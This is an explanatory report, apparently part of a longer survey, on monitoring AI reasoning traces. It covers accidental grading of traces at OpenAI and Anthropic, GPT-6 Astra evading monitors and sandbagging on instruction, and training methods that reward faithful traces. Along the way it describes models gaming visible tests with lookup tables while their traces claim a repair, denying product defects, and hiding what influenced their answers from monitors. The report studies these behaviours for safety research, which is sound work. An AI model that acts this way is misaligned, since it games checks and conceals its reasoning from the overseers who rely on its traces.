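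A small model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its trace is easier to monitor, presumably because the small model does less of its reasoning outside the trace. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Asking a model afterwards about its behaviour, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, also helped the monitor. The trace the model wrote before replying was more informative than the reply itself. Models evidently disclosed less when addressing the user, as the hint studies also found.

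A high score means that a reader can predict selected facts about what a model does, not that the trace produced the answer.

### Traces graded by accident

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had mistakenly let graders read the traces of several released models during training: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and every Instant model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The mistake did not extend to GPT-5.5. OpenAI had a policy against grading traces and found the errors with a new automated system. It found "no clear reductions" in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage, and has kept its policy.

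Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft and published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It describes two main lines of evidence. First, OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the traces with scores from graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference. Second, OpenAI tracked monitorability scores over the affected part of training, and they stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

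Graders that could see the traces agreed with graders that could not about as often as two versions of the grader without access, with slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect on scores. A small effect could have gone unnoticed. For example, if the two versions without access disagreed on 3 per cent of cases, nobody would notice that seeing the trace had changed the score in another 1 per cent.

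For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts in the relevant training. If seeing the trace changed 1 per cent of those scores, it would have affected

$$0.015 \times 0.01 = 0.00015$$

of the training. This is a tiny share, but Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1.5 billion would have been affected. That could exceed the total amount of training in most studies of how quickly traces deteriorate. OpenAI did run experiments of its own, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models had. But they covered only certain properties of a trace, such as how confident it sounds, and other properties might change faster.

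The review gives an example of damage that both lines of evidence would miss. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts. That would be about 15 in a million of all attempts (the review says 150, apparently by mistake). Over a long training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the desire. Its monitorability score would not change, because the rest of its traces would stay the same.

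Such a model would probably still reveal a plan to do something harmful, since it would need to reason about the plan. But researchers would lose the stray remarks that might have shown them its goals were wrong. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that the accidental grading led these models to suppress concerning remarks, and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. It also says the evidence would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively, because some of the claims rest on information the company did not share.

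Anthropic's errors were more extensive. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical fault exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same fault affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. An earlier, separate fault had exposed less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the traces of Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

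Redwood Research argues that the larger fault would have been easy to find. If someone had checked exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes, the chance of seeing at least one exposed trace would have been

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

For the smaller fault, the chance would have been at most about 1 per cent. A better method for rare faults is to change the trace, leave everything else in the episode alone, and see whether the reward changes. Researchers use the same test on a model when they edit its trace, but here it is applied to the grader. Redwood Research estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

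There is no direct evidence of how the exposure affected these Claude models. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report did not depend much on being able to monitor traces, so protecting them had not been a top priority. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do, but that the accidents are not the main reason. He thinks Claude's trace and output are not sharply separate, so training on the output affects both. If he is right, fixing the grading errors would leave most of the problem unsolved, because spillover contributes more to it.

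A new model could also inherit gaps in an older model's traces, because developers sometimes begin training new models on text written by older ones. Redwood Research therefore warns against focusing only on accidental grading.

### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra across most lengths of output, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, so shorter responses do not fully explain the decline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra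 violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, so lower monitorability does not mean that Astra misbehaves more.

Astra also has more control over what its trace looks like. OpenAI's measure of this ability, controllability, rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra, according to Forkast. In earlier work on controllability, OpenAI warned that if models can reshape their reasoning when they know it is being monitored, safety test results could look better than they should. A model that can alter its trace on request and still solve the problem can also more easily satisfy a reward for how the trace reads without changing how it reasons.

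These measurements do not isolate a cause, because Astra's greater ability to work without writing would reduce monitorability even if no grader had ever seen its traces. Some of what OpenAI wants to know is also visible only in the trace. In its system card, OpenAI counts how often a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, and after a revision in September 2026, it stresses that this covers only reasoning the model puts into words. If a model stopped writing such thoughts down, the count would fall even if it still acted on them. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core goal, but says the Astra results also show the need for ways to audit a model without relying on its trace.

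## Rewarding the link between trace and answer

A reward computed only from text cannot measure whether a model uses its reasoning steps, so a developer who wants to reward that use has to find out what the model would have written after a different trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gets these different traces from reinforcement learning itself, where the model already attempts each question several times. For any one output, the traces from the other attempts at the same question serve as the alternatives.

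### Comparing a trace with its alternatives

Suppose the model writes $n$ traces for question $x$, and $o_i$ is the output that followed trace $z_i$. The trace's reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{p}_i}, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{p(o_i \mid x, z_1) + \dots + p(o_i \mid x, z_n)}{n}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. The reward compares how probable the output is after its own trace with $\bar{p}_i$, its average probability across all the traces.

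In an example with two traces, a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the two probabilities were equal, the reward would be zero, because swapping the traces would make no difference. The highest possible reward with two traces is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose a model writes two traces for 17 × 45, one that correctly calculates 7 × 45 as 315 and one that gets 325. If the model adds up the numbers it wrote, it will answer 765 after the first trace and 775 after the second. Both traces then get a positive reward, even though the second is wrong. If the model instead works out 765 from the question each time, neither trace gets a reward. This is similar to an editing test, but the model wrote both traces itself, so it should be less likely to treat either as foreign text.

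The reward, averaged over many attempts, estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output when the question is already known. This average could rise just because traces that were already informative became more so. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the rewards at the 75th percentile of each group, so that training mostly works to improve the least informative traces.

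### Preventing a private code

A model could also raise its reward by inventing a code. It might start a trace with "First" whenever it was going to choose option A and "Let's see" whenever it was going to choose B. The answer would depend on the trace, but a reader would learn nothing from it.

To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the trained model's outputs can drift from those the original model would have produced after the same trace:

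$$\max_\theta\; R_{\text{MI}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\chi^2}\big(p_\theta(o \mid x, z)\,\|\,p_{\text{orig}}(o \mid x, z)\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $R_{\text{MI}}$ is the capped reward, $D_{\chi^2}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on drift. If "Let's see" did not make the original model choose B, teaching the new model to choose B after that phrase adds drift that counts toward this limit.

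The reward adjusts only how the model writes its trace, and the penalty adjusts only how it writes its output. So the training mainly teaches the model to write traces it would already follow, and does less to change how closely it follows a given trace. The two effects are not fully separate, because the same weights produce both the trace and the output.

When Anwar and colleagues removed the limit on drift in one experiment, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 27.4 per cent instead of 46.6, and the average trace grew from 515 to 1,931 tokens.

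### Repairing compressed traces

For that experiment, they had first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which cut the median length on GPQA-Diamond from 881 tokens to 261. A language model scored each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for whether it contained the reasoning needed to reach the output. The combined monitorability score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 with the shorter traces. Training on mutual information then raised the score to 3.66 and the median length to 384 tokens, recovering 56.3 per cent of the lost monitorability and keeping 80.2 per cent of the token savings.

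| Questions | Lost monitorability regained | Token savings kept | Accuracy before compression, after it, and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% | 50.4%, 44.3%, 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.6%, 75.5%, 76.7% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% | 77.9%, 58.8%, 64.2% |

The repair did not reduce accuracy, and neither did the same training on the uncompressed model, apart from a drop of less than one point on GPQA-Diamond at the looser limit. But a control that only rewarded longer traces restored monitorability about as well. Among GPQA-Diamond traces of similar length, the repaired model still scored slightly higher than the compressed one, 3.50 against 3.40. These scores come from a judge that reads the trace, so they don't show whether the model used it.

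Longer traces cannot explain the results on harmful requests. A 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for mutual information between trace and answer wrote shorter traces after training, yet a second model reading part of a trace became better at predicting whether the reply would be safe. On HarmBench, one of three sets of such requests, the second model's average accuracy across safe and unsafe replies rose from 63.8 to 74.6 per cent. Rewarding length instead lowered it to 58.6 per cent.

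### Did the traces gain influence?

Anwar and colleagues cut traces short to test how much they influenced the reply, using the same score that Yu and colleagues had used to study outcome rewards. On the harmful requests, the score did not improve, so the traces had no more effect on the replies than before. They did become a better guide to the replies, because fewer contained plans that the model did not carry out. Among partial traces on HarmBench that led to safe replies, the share containing a plan to comply with the request fell from 68.8 to 23.6 per cent.

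The influence score did increase, from 0.034 to 0.094, in a customer-service model that had learned from earlier training documents to deny product defects. The share of its outputs that agreed with the plan in the trace rose from 70.5 to 100 per cent.

The results on ordinary questions are much weaker. For the compressed model on GPQA-Diamond, Anwar and colleagues counted traces with at least one passage that clearly shifted the probability of the eventual answer by more than 0.10. The share rose from 37.4 to 41.9 per cent, but each figure has an uncertainty of about plus or minus seven points. The best evidence that this reward strengthens the link between trace and answer therefore comes from narrow tasks where earlier training had damaged the traces.

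Yu and colleagues rewarded influence more directly. To the usual reward for right answers, they added their influence score and a score for whether another model could work out the answer from the trace alone. For the second score, they deleted the answer wherever it appeared in the trace, then checked whether the other model gave the same answer with and without the question. Training with the combined reward improved both scores and matched the accuracy of training on right answers alone. A small amount of imitation training on good traces beforehand also helped.

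### Traces that help predict other answers

A trace can also earn its reward by helping someone else predict the model. In counterfactual simulation training, which Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, introduced, a second model called the simulator reads a question together with the first model's trace and answer. It then predicts the first model's answer to an altered question. The trace passes if the prediction is right:

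$$F = \mathbb{1}\left[\,g(x, z, a, x') = a'\,\right]$$

Here $x$, $z$ and $a$ are the question, trace and answer, $x'$ is the altered question, $a'$ is the model's answer to it, and $g$ is the simulator's prediction.

In the main experiments, the original question contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the altered question left it out. If the cue had changed the answer, the simulator needed the trace to show this. If it hadn't, a trace that attributed the answer to the cue would mislead the simulator. Hase and Potts penalised the model for writing a trace that gave the wrong impression of whether it had followed the cue, but not for following it.

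When a trace failed, an untrained copy of the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence openly, with up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. Training then made the successful version more likely and the failed one less likely. With rewriting, the monitoring score reached 78 per cent after two hours of training. Reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours because it had to sample traces until a good one appeared.

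One question was whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that the writer's husband had said he was saving, and the user added that they thought it was fine. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B called the act minor and agreed with the user, without mentioning the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it gave the same answer but wrote that people would usually judge the act unacceptable, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

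On MMLU, the score for detecting a cue's influence rose by 35 points. This score combines the shares of influenced and uninfluenced answers that the simulator correctly identifies. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12 per cent of influenced answers before training and 87 per cent afterwards, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Detection also improved for cues not included in the training. The model's accuracy usually fell by one or two points, which Hase and Potts attribute to not rewarding right answers.

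The method helped much less with ordinary changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of four sets of questions, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without the traces. There was no gain on MMLU.

The training also did little for cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34 to 72 per cent with persuading cues but only from 53 to 57 per cent with dissuading ones, even though the model had trained on dissuading cues and fitted those examples perfectly. This makes it doubtful that the model learned a general ability to report influences.

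Simulation training rewards a trace more for being accurate than for determining the answer. The rewriting model starts from a finished answer and adds an admission of what influenced it, so the training example contains an explanation written after the fact. A model trained on such examples learns to write the admission before answering, but the answer may already be determined by then. The simulator's predictions can't show whether it is, but an experimenter could check by deleting the admission and seeing whether the answer changes.

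### Restricting the direct path

Jia and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. The model attempts questions as usual, with both the question and its trace in view, and a program scores the answers. The difference comes when training adjusts the weights. They tried four ways of making it harder for that adjustment to strengthen the direct path from question to answer:

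- An update mask stops the answer's tokens from drawing on the question's tokens while the program calculates the adjustment.
- A gradient mask lets the answer draw on the question as usual, but blocks the learning signal that would strengthen that connection.
- The trace-gradient method lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- An adversarial method distorts the model's internal representation of the question, so that the model learns to rely on it less.

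In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model did arithmetic with a hint that was right 75 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. All four methods made the hinted number appear in the trace much more often. This is a loose measure of whether the model mentions the hint, because a trace that works out the sum without using the hint will usually contain the same number.

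A more direct test changed the hinted number in either the question or the trace and measured how far each change shifted the answer. If $K_z$ is the shift from changing the trace and $K_x$ the shift from changing the question, the balance is

$$B = \frac{K_z - K_x}{K_z + K_x}$$

With shifts of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the balance would be 0.5. Ordinary training pushed it further and further below zero, so the model was relying more on the question. With the two masks and the trace-gradient method, it stayed near or above zero. This is good evidence that training can change which of the two paths a model uses, though a balance near zero means the direct path still matters about as much as the trace.

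The methods did not stop models from cheating on a programming task. Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs, and the reward depended on tests the models could see. They learned to write a table of the expected results. This passed nearly all the visible tests, but the smaller model's programs passed only about a third of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the table almost never appeared in the traces. Three of the methods made it appear much more often, but the gradient mask did not.

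Even then, the trace could misdescribe the table. In an example that Jia and colleagues reproduce, the model discusses faults in the program in its traces and says it is giving a corrected version, then writes the table. Readers who understand the code can see the cheating, but anyone who trusts the description will think the model repaired the program.

Jia and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints in testing. The trace-gradient method matched ordinary training in accuracy, and the model followed wrong hints about as often under both. When it followed one after trace-gradient training, its trace usually contained some sign of the hint, about 90 per cent of the time on the looser of two counts, whereas such signs became rarer under ordinary training. The researchers could not test the two masks at this scale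 because the computation they require grows with the square of the text's length.

### Revealing a behaviour or replacing it

Training can make a trace match an output by changing either one. Anwar and colleagues call it revelation when the model behaves as before but its trace now shows what it is doing, and replacement when both the trace and the behaviour change. Their reward does not inherently favour either outcome. Which one happens depends partly on what the original model could already do. If it rarely described a behaviour openly, replacing that behaviour may be easier than revealing it.

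After the training, the customer-service model denied a defect in 24.5 per cent of the cases where there was one, down from 55.6 per cent. A monitor reading the trace caught 93.1 per cent of those denials, up from 39.5 per cent before the training. Without the limit on drift, the denials stopped completely.

A company would welcome fewer false denials, but a researcher who wanted to know why the original model made them would have less to study, because the new traces come from a model that behaves differently. Gagné and Smith had the same problem with the Tower of Hanoi, where asking people for reasons changed how they solved the puzzle.

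Replacement isn't always an improvement either. In one moral dilemma that Anwar and colleagues used as a test, a man's friend knew about his affair but told the man's wife that he didn't think there was one. The original model judged that the friend was in the wrong, and no passage in its trace had a clear effect on that answer. The trained model judged that the friend was not in the wrong, and two passages in its trace raised the share of continuations with this answer from 5 in 50 to 45 in 50. This trace influenced the answer far more than the original trace had, but its reasoning was worse, because it falsely claimed that the friend had not known about the affair.

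Simulation training can encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. A trace helps the simulator most when the simulator would otherwise have been wrong, usually because a cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts give these examples extra weight, which reinforces both admitting the cue's influence and following the cue. With a weight of 5, large models followed cues about as often as before. A higher weight could make them follow cues more often.

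### What the measures miss

Mutual information doesn't depend on what the words mean. Suppose a model cheated on half its programming tasks, wrote "I'll solve this properly" before every cheat, and wrote "I'll cheat" before every honest solution. The trace would predict the behaviour perfectly, so mutual information would be as high as if each statement were true. The limit on drift discourages the model from inventing such a code during training. But the limit is measured against the original model, not against how a human would read the words, so if the original already used some words in a private sense, the limit would help to preserve that sense.

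The reward also disappears when every trace leads to the same output. If 16 traces all correctly reach 765, that answer is about equally probable after each of them, so every trace scores close to zero whether or not the model used it. This is most likely on easy questions, where Boppana and colleagues also found the most performed reasoning. Longer outputs still vary in wording, but a trace can then score well by predicting the wording instead of the answer.

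The reward also does not distinguish reasoning from a bare statement of the answer. Anwar and colleagues tested this on 50 GPQA questions by replacing traces and rescoring the outputs. The average reward per output token was 0.100 for the original traces, 0.103 for the final answer alone, and 0.105 for the original reasoning with the answer added. An unrelated trace followed by the right answer received −0.106, so the reward did not depend only on whether the answer was present.

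The trained models rarely replaced reasoning with a copied answer, and removing the copies hardly affected monitorability. However, a trace could consist of steps the model never used, followed by a line stating the result. The output would depend only on that line, but the whole trace would be rewarded, so performed reasoning could survive this training.

The influence score that Yu and colleagues reward has a different loophole. It is high when the answer becomes probable only near the end of the trace, so a model could raise it by delaying the decisive step. Their second score only partly prevents this, because another model can still recover the answer from a trace that delays that step.

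In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one measure of faithfulness improves others. They drew several traces per question from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored them on one measure, and trained the models to prefer the highest-scoring trace. Four of the measures alter the trace by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. Training on one of these improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. About half the comparisons would show some improvement by chance even if the training had no effect on the other measures.

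A measure that alters the model instead of the text was a better training target. It makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. Training on it improved the text-based measures in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not a single quantity, so a gain on one measure is not enough to show that traces have become more faithful in general.

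Measures of dependence are themselves difficult to check. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs did so in 54.3 per cent. One of their measures of dependence, which hides the trace while the model produces its answer, ranked the models in the opposite order, and they treat this as a fault in the measure. But a trace can mention a hint even when the answer doesn't depend on the trace, so the measure may have been right.

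### Training traces or leaving them alone

OpenAI advises against strong pressure on traces because a model may learn to hide what a grader penalizes. That concern applies much less to these methods. Under the mutual-information reward, no grader judges the trace's content, and omitting something that decides the output usually lowers the score because the output becomes harder to predict from the trace. Restricting the direct path doesn't involve scoring the trace. Simulation training does use a reader, but it rewards the model for disclosure.

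Anwar and colleagues present their method as a supplement to protecting traces. They also checked whether it made GPT-OSS-120B better at controlling its trace on request, an ability that could help a model evade monitoring. After adjusting for length, they found no meaningful change. The compressed model followed such instructions 6.1 per cent of the time before the repair and 7.0 per cent afterwards at the looser limit on drift.

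A better reason for caution is that training on a test makes the test less informative. Once a model has learned to admit that a professor's opinion swayed it, its admissions are weak evidence about influences that the training did not cover. A developer who had tested Qwen3-235B only with persuading cues would have seen a large improvement and missed the failure on dissuading ones. So developers who train for faithfulness need to keep some tests out of training, preferably tests that work differently.

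It is also unclear how long the gains last. Anwar and colleagues applied their reward in a separate stage after other training, and they say it is still an open question whether its effects survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers alone would again reward any way of reaching the answer, including ones that bypass the trace.
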